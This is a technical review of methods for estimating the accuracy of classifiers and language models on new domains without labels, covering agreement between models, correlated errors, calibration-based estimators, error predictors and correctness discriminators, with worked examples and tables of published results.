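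Saving copies of a model at regular intervals during a single training run takes less computation than training several models separately. When Baek and colleagues tried this on images, the estimation errors were 2.2 points on one dataset and 3.6 on another, compared with 1.1 and 2.1 for separately trained models. The restaurant company still can't use this method if it has only the bookseller's finished classifier and can't train others.

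### When the line fails

The main results leave out every shift on which the agreement line had an R-squared of 0.95 or less. All the excluded shifts involved images, so the filter didn't improve the results on text. The filter is fair to apply because it needs no target labels, but a user whose data fail it gets no estimate from this method. ATC beat both versions of ALine on 10 of the 12 excluded shifts.

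Estimates can also be badly wrong when the fit is just below the cut-off. On one set of blurred photographs, the agreement line had an R-squared of 0.93, but the ALine estimates were off by about 65%. Even a good fit can't guarantee a good estimate, because the agreement line would be the same in the two cities with opposite labels.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows mathematically, for linear classifiers, how the linear relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on new data can fail. For this to happen, the classifier has to put weight on features irrelevant to the label, the shift has to move those features in a harmful direction on average, and the classifier's decisions have to be near the boundary between labels. A classifier that learned from noisy labels to treat a brand name as praise might meet these conditions on reviews where that brand is common.

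The most important failure for current practice involves models that have not been fine-tuned for the task, because many people now use language models by prompting alone. Saxena and colleagues tested checkpoints of OLMo-7B, copies saved during its pretraining, on question answering without any further training. Neither the checkpoints' scores nor their agreement followed a clear line. The test covered one model at different stages of pretraining, not several finished models.

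A single line fitted to both prompted and fine-tuned models could also be wrong for each group. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) compared more than 350 models on 16 datasets. In many cases, the score on the source alone determined the score on the target. However, scores dropped less in new domains for models given only instructions or a few examples in the prompt than for fully fine-tuned ones, so the two groups would lie on different lines.

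### Shared errors among large language models

Since 2025, research on large language models has mostly examined how well agreement between models indicates correctness. This depends on how often models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On a leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

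More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction matters because two independent models that are each 90% accurate agree on at least 81% of questions by chance.

Models from 2026 also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses people had marked as better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, compared with 0.21 for ten judges based on smaller open models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority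 vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Evidence on inference comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a test of nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 pairs from MNLI. If k models have an average error correlation of φ, their votes carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

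independent votes. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, though independent errors would make this happen less than once. When all nine gave the same label, it was right 90.9% of the time. These numbers probably overstate the problem on ordinary text, because Kohli chose the pairs so that a third were ones on which people disagreed strongly.

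An obvious remedy is to combine models from different companies, but this may help less than one would hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

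If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 1% of the time. Using simple classifiers applied to models' internal activations, Gorbett and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. These correlations would raise the 1% to 4.2% and 3.3%. In their measurements, pairing models across families reduced shared acceptance of false claims only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, shared acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Differences in accuracy between models mattered more than the family they came from.

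Agreement can also be measured among repeated answers from one model. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions. The rank correlation between a model's consistency and whether its most common answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. On graduate-level science questions where at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, its most common answer was wrong 48% of the time.

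A second model can still provide information that the first one's confidence lacks. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) measured how low a probability one model assigned to the words of another's answer. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, this measure picked out wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own uncertainty. As with the embedding distances that Chang and colleagues tested, ranking individual answers well doesn't guarantee a good estimate of accuracy.

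These findings are strong evidence against treating agreement as a direct estimate of accuracy. They are weaker evidence against agreement-on-the-line, which can tolerate many shared errors as long as the models also share errors on the source domain and the shared errors on source and target stay in the expected proportion. The studies measure shared errors within datasets, not how they change from one domain to another. Someone who prompts several current models could fit the accuracy and agreement lines on domains that already have labels and see whether they match. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small labelled sample to measure the models' accuracy and find the mistakes they share.

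Some shared errors can be detected without labels. Gorbett and colleagues give models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as the claims that 61 is below 72 and that 61 is above 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The 6 contradictions show that the shared error rate is at least 6%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model accepts only the false claim, which looks the same as a correct answer without labels. In the models' written answers, this check caught 30% to 78% of shared errors, so finding no contradictions doesn't mean that the models are right.

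## Named entities in financial text: when confidence itself shifts

A language model that writes out its answers can have several confidence scores for the same answer, and a new domain may affect each differently. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares such scores for finding the names of people, organizations and places in text. Its calibration results give a good idea of how well accuracy estimates for whole datasets would have worked, though the paper doesn't make such estimates.

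They trained models on sentences from financial agreements that companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, then tested them on filings, financial news and tweets.

| Texts | Sentences or tweets | Names | People | Organizations | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filings, training | 1,014 | 980 | 648 | 175 | 157 |
| Filings, test | 299 | 295 | 201 | 56 | 38 |
| News, test | 300 | 322 | 78 | 151 | 93 |
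| Tweets, test | 300 | 619 | 381 | 135 | 103 |

The mix of labels changes along with the style. People make up 66% of the names in the training filings but 24% in the news. The tweets are about general topics, and Zheng and colleagues chose them as an extreme case.

Zheng and colleagues trained three models, all very small by current standards. One was a BERT tagger, which labels each word in the text. The other two were versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which write out a list of the names and their types. The researchers trained BERT and the smaller Qwen three times each and the larger Qwen once.

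### Four confidences

BERT's confidence in a name is the highest label probability at each word, averaged over the words in the name. For Qwen, the main signals were:

- **Whole-output probability:** exp((1/n) Σ log p_i), where p_i is the probability of the i-th of the n tokens (words or pieces of words) in the output.
- **Span probability:** the same formula, but only for the tokens of the name itself.
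- **Agreement among repeated samples:** the share of five further answers, generated with some randomness, that contain the same name with the same type.

The span probability and the whole-output probability can differ widely. Suppose three of an output's 20 tokens belong to a name and have a probability of 0.5 each, and the other 17 are brackets, quotation marks and other formatting with a probability of 1. The span probability is 0.5, but the whole-output probability is 0.5^(3/20) ≈ 0.90. Zheng and colleagues think whole-output probability did badly in new domains because the model assigns high probability to the formatting whatever the text is about. On tweets, the average stayed above 0.9 even for wrong answers.

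The table shows how well each signal separated right names from wrong ones (AUC) and its expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points. The Qwen results are for the smaller model.

| Signal | AUC: filings | News | Tweets | ECE: filings | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, maximum probability | 0.922 | 0.633 | 0.615 | 10.2 | 7.1 | 7.4 |
| Qwen, whole output | 0.839 | 0.661 | 0.626 | 51.2 | 59.3 | 58.6 |
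| Qwen, span | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.721 | 36.2 | 40.7 | 37.0 |
| Qwen, agreement of samples | 0.690 | 0.671 | 0.682 | 11.6 | 12.0 | 10.0 |

BERT's confidence was the best signal on filings but the worst on news and tweets. Span probability worsened much less, and on tweets it was clearly better than whole-output probability. On news, the differences between the three Qwen signals were small compared with the variation between training runs.

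Zheng and colleagues conclude that the weaker model gives the more useful uncertainty estimate under domain shift. This may overrate Qwen, because AUC depends on how easy a model's mistakes are to spot. About 4 to 8% of the names Qwen wrote didn't appear in the text, a mistake that BERT can't make. On tweets, two thirds of these invented names were in the lowest third by span probability, which raises Qwen's AUC. The evidence for span probability is also weaker with the larger Qwen model, whose signals all had an AUC of 0.64 to 0.66 on tweets.

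Confidence was still useful for deciding which sentences to send to a person. On filings, the smaller model made errors in 34.3% of sentences, but in fewer than 2% of the sentences in the top 40% by span confidence. On news, the error rate fell from 58.8% to between 15 and 25% if the model answered only a small share of sentences. About 95% of tweets contained an error, and no signal could identify a large group of error-free tweets. The rate is high partly because a text is scored as wrong if even one name is wrong, and the tweets have twice as many names each.

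### Poor ranking with good calibration

BERT's calibration error (ECE) was slightly lower on news and tweets than on filings, even though its confidence had become much worse at ranking names. The error of average confidence (AC) as an estimate of accuracy can't exceed the ECE. BERT's precision, the share of its predicted names that were right, fell from about 67% on filings to 39% on news. AC would have missed the precision on news by at most 7.1 points, so BERT's mean confidence must have fallen a long way too. Assuming that precision hadn't changed would have given an error of 28 points. Labelling 30 of the predicted names would typically give an error of about 7.1 points, so even this upper limit on AC's error is useful for a method without labels.

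However, AC can estimate only precision here, because a name that the model misses has no confidence score. BERT found 74% of the names in filings but only 18% of those in tweets.

Agreement among samples also had a low ECE. At low and middle levels of agreement, the share of names that were right matched the share of samples that contained them, but on news and tweets, accuracy fell in the highest-confidence group instead of rising. Zheng and colleagues inspected the outputs and found that the model kept labeling prominent capitalized words as people or organizations in all five samples. Asking the model again does not correct a bias of this kind. A company that automatically accepts names found in every sample would be relying on the group where high agreement stops indicating high accuracy, and could not detect the problem from the low overall ECE.

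### How calibration error becomes estimation error

The error of AC is mean confidence minus the share of answers that are right. If we divide the answers into groups by confidence, it is

AC error = Σ (group size / n) × (mean confidence in group − accuracy in group)

This is the ECE formula without the absolute values, so overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel. Here are two invented cases, each with 100 names from news, split into two groups of 50.

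| | First group | Second group | Mean confidence | Share right | ECE | AC error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors cancel | 95% confident, 80% right | 45% confident, 60% right | 70% | 70% | 15 | 0 |
| Shared overconfidence | 95% confident, 80% right | 75% confident, 60% right | 85% | 70% | 15 | 15 |

The two models have the same accuracy and ECE. AC is exactly right for one but 15 points too high for the other, because both of that model's groups are overconfident.

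Qwen's span probability seems close to the second case, since Zheng and colleagues describe it as severely overconfident. If it was overconfident at every level, its mean equals the true precision plus the ECE. That makes it possible to work out what AC and difference of confidences (DoC) would have estimated:

| | Filings | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| True precision | 40.5% | 30.7% | 30.8% |
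| AC | 76.7% | 71.4% | 67.8% |
| DoC | (source) | 35.2% | 31.6% |

AC would be useless here, but DoC would be off by only 4.5 points on news and 0.8 on tweets, because Qwen was nearly as overconfident on filings as in the other domains.

DoC's error is the gap between confidence and accuracy on the target minus the same gap on the source. AC's error is the target gap alone, so DoC beats AC when both gaps have the same sign and the target gap is more than half the size of the source gap. Kivimäki and colleagues wrongly say that the model must become even more over- or underconfident on the target. If it is overconfident by 10 points on the source and only 8 on the target, DoC is still the better estimate, off by 2 points where AC is off by 8.

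### Average confidence on simulated data

Kivimäki and colleagues tested the link between calibration and estimation most directly, using simulated data so that they could control the shift. Each example had two numerical features and one of two labels. Some examples were easy, and others were hard because their labels were partly random. The researchers raised the share of hard examples from 20% to as much as 60% without changing the labelling rule, so this was pure covariate shift. They tested seven classifiers, none of them neural networks, on batches of 500 examples. They calibrated the models with isotonic regression, which uses held-out data to fit a rising step function from confidence to accuracy.

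The table shows mean absolute errors in points, averaged over all models and degrees of shift. The best boundary between the two labels was a straight line in one experiment and a curve in the other.

| Estimator | Straight boundary | Curved boundary |
|---|---|---|
| AC, uncalibrated | 2.4 | 6.1 |
| AC, calibrated | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| DoC, calibrated | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| ATC, uncalibrated | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| ATC, calibrated | 4.9 | 12.6 |

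So the simplest method did at least as well as the more complex ones. (The table leaves out uncalibrated DoC because some of those results look wrong. Without any shift, DoC should roughly equal the source accuracy and miss by about 1 point, but Kivimäki and colleagues report 8.5 points for one classifier.)

Across models and degrees of shift, the error of calibrated AC correlated with calibration error at 0.980 in the first experiment and 0.991 in the second. Some correlation is inevitable, since both are averages of the same gaps. The second figure also depends heavily on two simple models, logistic regression and naive Bayes, that couldn't learn the curved boundary. For the other five models, calibration error ranged from 0.4 to 4.1 points, but AC's error stayed between 0.9 and 1.5.

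Before calibration and without any shift, naive Bayes had a calibration error of 21.4 points, but AC's estimate of its accuracy was off by only 2.1 points because the gaps between confidence and accuracy mostly cancelled. After the smallest shift, the estimate was off by 14.7 points. Cancellation on the source is therefore no reason to trust AC on the target.

Logistic regression failed in another way. After calibration, its calibration error on the source was just 0.1 points. As hard examples became more common, its accuracy fell from 80% to 52% while its mean confidence stayed near 79%, probably because it gave easy and hard examples almost the same confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that a model that does this can still look well calibrated. Ranking matters even for whole-dataset estimates, because when hard texts become more common, mean confidence can fall only if the model is less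 confident on those texts.

Kivimäki and colleagues also found that average thresholded confidence (ATC) did very badly with a nearest-neighbour classifier, missing by 22 points before calibration even without a shift. They suspect that the classifier's confidence, a vote among a few neighbours, is too coarse. Agreement among five samples has the same weakness, because it can take only six values. Suppose 70% of names in filings have five votes, 15% have four and 15% have fewer. If the source error is 20%, ATC needs a threshold with 20% of the names below it, but the nearest possible shares are 15% and 30%.

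AC also gives a confidence interval. If the model is calibrated and its mistakes are independent, an answer with confidence s adds s(1 − s) to the variance of the number of right answers. For 80 names with 95% confidence and 20 with 50% confidence, the estimate is 86 right answers with a standard deviation of about 3, so the 95% interval is roughly 80 to 92. Such intervals were about right on simulated data that was calibrated by design. But they don't account for miscalibration, so for Qwen's span probability on news the interval would be narrow and about 40 points too high.

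The simulated data resemble text only in that some examples are harder than others. The shift changed how common each kind of example was but introduced no new kinds. Tweets contain names, abbreviations and capitalization that are new to a model trained on filings. Kivimäki and colleagues advise against relying on these estimators when the labelling rule may have changed, and recommend monitoring the inputs for anything the model hasn't seen before. Their results are good evidence that AC works when calibration holds, but we can't infer from them how often calibration holds for text.

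### Large language models in new domains

In *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), Saeed, Kumar and colleagues measured the calibration of Qwen3 models that choose from a numbered list of answers. The next table shows their results for the 4-billion-parameter model before and after they used four familiar tasks to train it and fit a temperature.

| Test data | Original accuracy | Original ECE | ECE after training and scaling |
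|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 91.1% | 8.4 | 3.8 |
| MMLU | 71.0% | 26.0 | 7.7 |
| Financial tweets, 20 topics | 60.2% | 37.5 | 16.7 |
| Banking queries, 77 intents | 55.4% | 40.0 | 12.8 |

The original model may have been overconfident at every level. Its mean confidence was over 99% on the familiar tasks and still about 95% on banking queries. DoC wouldn't have helped much, because confidence fell by 4 points while accuracy fell by 36. Training and scaling hardly changed the accuracy but greatly improved the calibration. AC would then be off by at most 13 points on banking queries, which is far better than assuming no change in accuracy but still too inaccurate for many decisions. Calibrating on the source is therefore worthwhile even when the calibration doesn't fully carry over.

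Many commercial models don't give users token probabilities, but users can ask them to state their confidence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) did this with 11 models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, so AC would have overestimated accuracy by 9 points. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people often are.

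This pattern is bad for DoC. In one test, models guessed the age at which a person would die and stated how likely the guess was to be within a given number of years. With a margin of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. With a margin of 1 year, confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. If we treat the easy version as the source, DoC estimates 92.0 − (80.5 − 34.2) = 45.7% for the hard version, which is 36 points too high. AC is 25 points too high. DoC does worse because the models were underconfident on the easy version, so it raised the estimate for the hard version, where they were overconfident.

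Reasoning models did much better on this test, with an average ECE of 3.7 points against 15.0 for the others. But the most accurate model may not be the best calibrated, as ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) found when they tested the stated confidence of 15 frontier models in *ConfidenceBench*. Developers' reports may not help users judge calibration, since *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) found no calibration results in any of the reports it examined.

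Repeated sampling is a promising alternative for models whose token probabilities are unavailable. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tested it on nine open reasoning models. They measured how often 100 further answers matched the first one. Used as a confidence score, this agreement rate had an average ECE of 9.0 points, compared with 19.7 for token probabilities. Its ECE was much lower on mathematics (3.7) than on question answering (14.4).

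In their tests of domain shift, the figures were 7.4 and 17.5. These don't show that agreement withstands a shift, because the tests changed the calibration data, which plain agreement doesn't use. Its ECE differs only because the mix of test questions changed.

Zollo and colleagues also developed a method that takes less computation but does depend on calibration data. They have the model answer each of a few hundred unlabelled questions several times, then train a predictor of whether the answers will match. After that, each new question needs only one answer. With two answers per question, calibrating on a different dataset raised the method's ECE from 4.6 points to 9.5 on mathematics and from 11.9 to 15.7 on question answering. It still did better than token probabilities.

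Unanimous wrong answers remain a problem for both methods. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tested a system that estimates confidence from a model's record on earlier questions. When the system treated the majority answer as correct instead of using true labels, its confidence rose by 13 to 25 points on questions where the samples agreed on a wrong answer. Such errors can only raise AC. If 10% of a model's answers are unanimous and wrong, they add 10 points to the estimate, which is then accurate only if underconfidence on the other answers lowers it by 10 points.

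## Predicting errors with a second model: tweets from 15 cities and reviews of 15 product types

An error predictor is a second model that judges whether the first model's answers are right. It may catch mistakes that the first model's confidence doesn't reveal. Rammouz and colleagues tested how well such predictors rank domains, using tweets from 15 American cities and Amazon reviews of 15 product types. The rankings were fairly good for the cities but mostly poor for the product types.

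### From predicted errors to a ranking

The procedure for the tweets, where the task is to detect offensive language, runs as follows:

1. Train or prompt a base classifier with labelled tweets from one city, such as Detroit.
2. Compare its answers with the true labels to get examples of right and wrong answers.
3. Train or prompt an error predictor with these examples.
4. Run both models on unlabelled tweets from the other cities.
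5. Estimate the accuracy in each city as the share of answers that the error predictor accepts, and rank the cities by this estimate.

If g(x) is the predicted chance that the classifier is wrong about text x, the estimate for a city with n tweets is

estimated accuracy = 1 − (number of tweets with g(x) > 0.5) / n

If the error predictor flags 30 of 200 answers on tweets from Chicago and 50 of 200 on tweets from Miami, the estimated accuracies are 85% and 75%, so Chicago ranks higher.

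The four base classifiers were a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a linear model that uses word counts, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B with a few examples in the prompt. The same four kinds of model, plus Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-32B, also served as error predictors. The language models received a text and the classifier's label and answered "correct" or "error". To do this, a language model more or less has to label the text itself, so the estimate is close to how often the two models agree and has the same weakness when they share mistakes.

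### Rank correlations on tweets and reviews

The table shows the rank correlation between estimated and true accuracy, averaged over the 15 choices of training domain.

| Error predictor or baseline | Tweets | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.635 | −0.015 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.625 | 0.392 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.527 | −0.086 |
| RoBERTa | 0.419 | −0.057 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.314 | −0.139 |
| Linear model | 0.126 | 0.346 |
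| Baseline: GPT-4o-mini's own confidence | 0.253 | 0.157 |
| Baseline: label embeddings | 0.042 | 0.302 |

Llama was the only predictor that did reasonably well on both datasets, but its correlation on reviews ranged from 0.005 when the training data was about software to 0.588 when it was about gift cards. On tweets, Gemma's correlations stayed between 0.56 and 0.71 whichever city supplied the examples.

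The embedding baseline compares the texts of labels, not the inputs from two domains. It takes the embedding of the predicted label, such as "offensive", and finds its highest similarity to any of the possible labels. Read literally, the formula gives 1 for every text, because the predicted label is itself one of the possible labels. The published correlations must therefore come from some departure from the formula, perhaps because the language models worded their labels slightly differently. So the 0.042 isn't evidence against discrepancy, nor is the 0.302 evidence for it. The tables also omit the most obvious alternatives, the base classifier's own confidence and the text drift measures.

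### Did the product types differ too little?

Rammouz and colleagues attribute the weak results on reviews to the narrow range of true accuracies. The standard deviation was 1.5 percentage points across product types and 2.8 across cities. When domains have nearly equal accuracy, small errors in the estimates can change their ranking.

Some of that 1.5-point spread must be sampling error, and how much depends on the size of the test sets. The paper describes a sample of 1,000 reviews for each of three labels, which implies 3,000 reviews per product type if each type was sampled separately. If the sample was instead 1,000 per label across all 15 types, each type would have only about 200 reviews. Chance alone would then spread a classifier's accuracies by about 3 points, twice the spread in the data, so 3,000 is much more plausible. The tweets come from *Measuring Geographic Performance Disparities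 of Offensive Language Classifiers* (Lwowski, Rad and Rios, 2022), which lists between 906 and 1,002 tweets per city.

| | Cities | Product types |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 81% | 70% |
| Texts per domain | about 940 | 3,000 |
| Standard deviation of accuracy, in points | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Standard error from sampling, in points | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Standard deviation without sampling error, in points | 2.5 | 1.2 |

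For product types, the standard error is more than half of the observed spread, but sampling error's share of the variance is the square of that ratio, or about 31%. For cities, the share is about 21%. An estimator that gave every domain's exact long-run accuracy would still have a correlation of about 0.83 with the measured accuracies of the product types and 0.89 with those of the cities, so noise in the test sets can't by itself explain correlations near zero.

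The estimator's own errors matter more. If they are independent of the true accuracies, and s and e are the standard deviations of the true accuracies and of the errors, the correlation is

r = s / √(s² + e²)

Llama's correlation of 0.625 on tweets, with s = 2.8, implies that e is about 3.5 points. The same e with s = 1.5 gives a correlation of 0.39 on reviews, and the actual figure was 0.392, so the narrower spread can explain Llama's result. It explains the other results less well. By the same calculation, Gemma should have had 0.40 and RoBERTa 0.24, but both were slightly below zero, and the linear model did better on reviews than on tweets. With 14 test domains, a single rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.28, and averaging over training domains reduces this less than one might hope because the test domains are nearly the same each time. Chance could explain a miss like Gemma's,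 but most of these predictors may instead work poorly on reviews.

Label shift is another possible explanation. Reviews had equal numbers of positive, neutral and negative labels by design, while the share of offensive tweets ranged from 23% in Miami to 45% in El Paso. If a classifier is right on 90% of inoffensive tweets and 65% of offensive ones, its accuracy is 84% in Miami and 79% in El Paso. An error predictor could rank these cities well just by predicting more errors on tweets that contain insults. A simple check would be to rank the cities by the share of tweets that the classifier labels offensive.

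Rammouz and colleagues also tested their explanation by simulation. They started with perfect answers in one domain and added more errors in each of the others, which widened the range of true accuracies. Correlations rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. In one version they added errors at random, and in the other only where the error predictor had already flagged a mistake. The random version supports the claim that the range matters, but the other is weak evidence about real data because its added errors always match the predictor's flags.

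### Good rankings from inaccurate predictors

The second part of their explanation is that rankings are more reliable when the error predictor's predictions match the classifier's actual mistakes. The results on tweets don't fit this well. The linear model was the most accurate error predictor, at 82.5%, but had the lowest rank correlation of the six. Llama was right only 64.4% of the time but had nearly the highest correlation.

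A predictor that always predicted "correct" would have been right on about 81% of the tweets, because that was the classifiers' average accuracy, and would have given every city the same estimate. The linear model probably behaved similarly, since it barely beat 81%.

Llama seems to have made the opposite mistake. It misjudged 35.6% of the answers, but the classifiers were wrong on only 19% of the tweets, so it must have marked correct answers as wrong on at least 17% of the tweets. Its average accuracy estimate was therefore at most 2 points too high and may have been up to 36 points too low. Its published F1 score suggests an estimate near 50%, when the true accuracy was 81%. One likely reason is that Lwowski and colleagues counted any profanity as offensive, as well as phrases such as "Wuhan virus", while a language model given only a few examples may label friendly swearing as harmless.

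False alarms that are about equally common in every city don't change the ranking, so a platform could still use Llama's estimates to find where its filter does worst. But Lwowski and colleagues calculated that, with about 900 to 1,000 tweets, a standard test is likely to detect a difference between two accuracies only if it is about 5 points or more. Many pairs of cities differ by less than that, so their order in the ranking is uncertain.

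### Learning from other labelled tasks

A predictor can also learn to estimate a model's overall accuracy directly, without judging individual answers. In *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data*, Fu, Ye and colleagues (2023) did this for language models given a few solved examples in the prompt. They predicted accuracy on new tasks, which is harder than predicting it on new kinds of text for the same task.

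A dataset's confidence profile consists of evenly spaced percentiles of the model's confidences on all the questions, either 20 or 100 of them depending on the dataset. A small second model, called a meta-model, learns from labelled datasets to predict accuracy from these profiles. For example, it might train on one task with confidences mostly near 0.9 and an accuracy of 70%, and another with confidences spread between 0.3 and 0.6 and an accuracy of 35%. The simplest meta-model averages the accuracies of the three labelled datasets whose profiles are most similar to the new one. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, has the lowest average error.

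Averaging the confidences in the first profile would give an accuracy estimate of about 90%. The meta-model can learn that a confidence of 0.9 usually corresponds to an accuracy of 70%. In this it is much like the regression that Elsahar and Gallé fitted, but it takes the whole distribution of confidences as input.

The experiments covered 91 datasets and four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The table gives mean absolute errors in points for the two largest models. The last column shows how many labelled examples from the new task would give an error at least as large as the meta-model's.

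| Tasks and model | XGBoost | Average accuracy of the other tasks | Average confidence | ATC | Worth in labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama 13B | 5.0 | 9.9 | 5.1 | 20.5 | 32 |
| MMLU, OPT 13B | 4.5 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 24.7 | 32 |
| Other multiple choice, Llama 13B | 11.5 | 11.4 | 8.6 | 24.1 | 8 |
| Other multiple choice, OPT 13B | 2.5 | 11.5 | 7.1 | 29.4 | 128 |
| Questions without a passage, Llama 13B | 9.0 | 13.1 | not applicable | 31.8 | 8 |
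| Questions without a passage, OPT 13B | 6.0 | 18.0 | not applicable | 30.3 | 16 |

Across all 12 combinations of model and task collection, the estimates were on average about as accurate as those from testing on 40 labeled examples. The best meta-model beat every baseline in eight of them, though choosing the best of three after seeing the results makes the method look slightly better than it is. Where it lost to the simple average, there was often little to predict. For example, OPT's accuracy on MMLU was about 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

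ATC's estimates were off by 20 to 30 points when its threshold had to carry over between different tasks instead of between similar collections of text. Fu and colleagues averaged its estimates over all the labelled tasks, but the errors were still large.

They also used the meta-model to choose the best prompt for a task. The chosen prompts beat the average prompt in only 7 of the 12 settings and captured about 16% of the gain available from the best prompt. An estimator that distinguishes hard tasks from easy ones may still fail to distinguish better prompts from worse ones for the same task, just as most of the error predictors failed to distinguish between product types.

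The meta-model reduces the labelling needed only for someone who already has many labelled tasks. It also requires the language model's probabilities. Fu and colleagues left out instruction-tuned models, which most people use today.

### Upper and lower bounds

All of these methods return a single number without showing how reliable it is. Yao and Koller (2023), in *Predicting generalization performance with correctness discriminators*, get a range by training five error predictors, called discriminators, to judge whether a model's output is correct. The discriminators differ only in their random starting points. The lower bound is the share of outputs that all five accept, and the upper bound is the share that at least one accepts. If all five accept 6 of 10 outputs and at least one accepts 8, the range is 60% to 80%.

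Training a discriminator requires examples of mistakes, and a fully trained model makes hardly any on its own training data. Yao and Koller therefore saved copies of the model during training and collected their wrong outputs. This needs no labels beyond those in the original training set. But a partly trained model's mistakes may differ from those the finished model makes on new text, and Yao and Koller acknowledge that they can't yet say when the method will fail.

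The tasks were tagging words, parsing sentences and translating sentences into formal commands. An output counted as correct only if every part of it was right. These are some of the ranges from discriminators built on T5, a language model from Google:

| Test | True accuracy | Predicted range |
|---|---|---|
| Formal meaning, new combinations of known words (COGS) | 91.4% | 90.2–92.1% |
| Requests to an assistant, new domains (TOPv2) | 73.0% | 66.0–82.3% |
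| Tagging, from news to mixed genres | 61.0% | 37.8–86.2% |
| Parsing, from news to mixed genres | 33.8% | 17.9–57.5% |

The true accuracy fell inside the range on nine of ten datasets with T5 and on eight with RoBERTa, and was about half a point outside it on the rest. But a wide range can easily contain the true accuracy. Yao and Koller describe their bounds as remarkably close together, which fits the first row much better than the last two.

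The paper doesn't report how many labelled examples would give equally narrow ranges, but a rough estimate is possible. A 95% confidence interval as narrow as the range for TOPv2 would take about 115 labelled examples. Matching the range for tagging would take about 16, and matching the one for COGS would take more than 3,000. This comparison favours the discriminators, because their ranges have no stated probability of containing the true accuracy. Five discriminators trained on the same examples can all accept the same wrong output, which makes both the upper and lower bounds too high.

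When used as single estimates, the midpoints of the T5 ranges were off by an average of 3.2 points over the ten datasets, compared with 9.5 for ATC and about 20 for both average confidence and DoC. The DoC figure looks suspicious because DoC was also off by 13 to 20 points on the three test sets that come from the same source as the training data. It should be nearly right on those, since there is no domain shift. Either the held-out sets were much easier than the test sets or something went wrong in the calculation, so T5's advantage over DoC is probably smaller than it seems.

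### Correctness models on new models and new datasets

More recent error predictors learn from the records of several models at once. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on eight language models' right and wrong answers to MMLU questions. They had first found that a model isn't especially good at predicting whether its own answers are correct. Qwen2.5-72B predicted the correctness of Llama3-70B's answers better than Llama3-70B itself did, apparently because it could answer more of the questions correctly. When the two models were given only the questions, without Llama3-70B's answers, they predicted about equally well.

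The trained predictor also worked for models not included in its training, which is encouraging for using an outside model as the judge. On answers from Qwen3-32B, its calibration error (ECE) was 2.9 points, compared with 7.4 for the larger model's own probabilities.

New datasets were harder for the predictor than new models. The table shows its results when Xiao and colleagues moved it from MMLU to TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions.

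| Predictor | AUC | ECE, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on TriviaQA | 0.895 | 2.3 |
| Trained on MMLU | 0.896 | 10.5 |
| Trained on MMLU, recalibrated on 5% of TriviaQA | 0.896 | 3.1 |

The predictor from MMLU ranked answers as well as one trained on the new dataset, but its probabilities were no longer right. Chang and colleagues found the same with embedding distances. The average of the predictor's probabilities could be off by up to 10.5 points on the new dataset.

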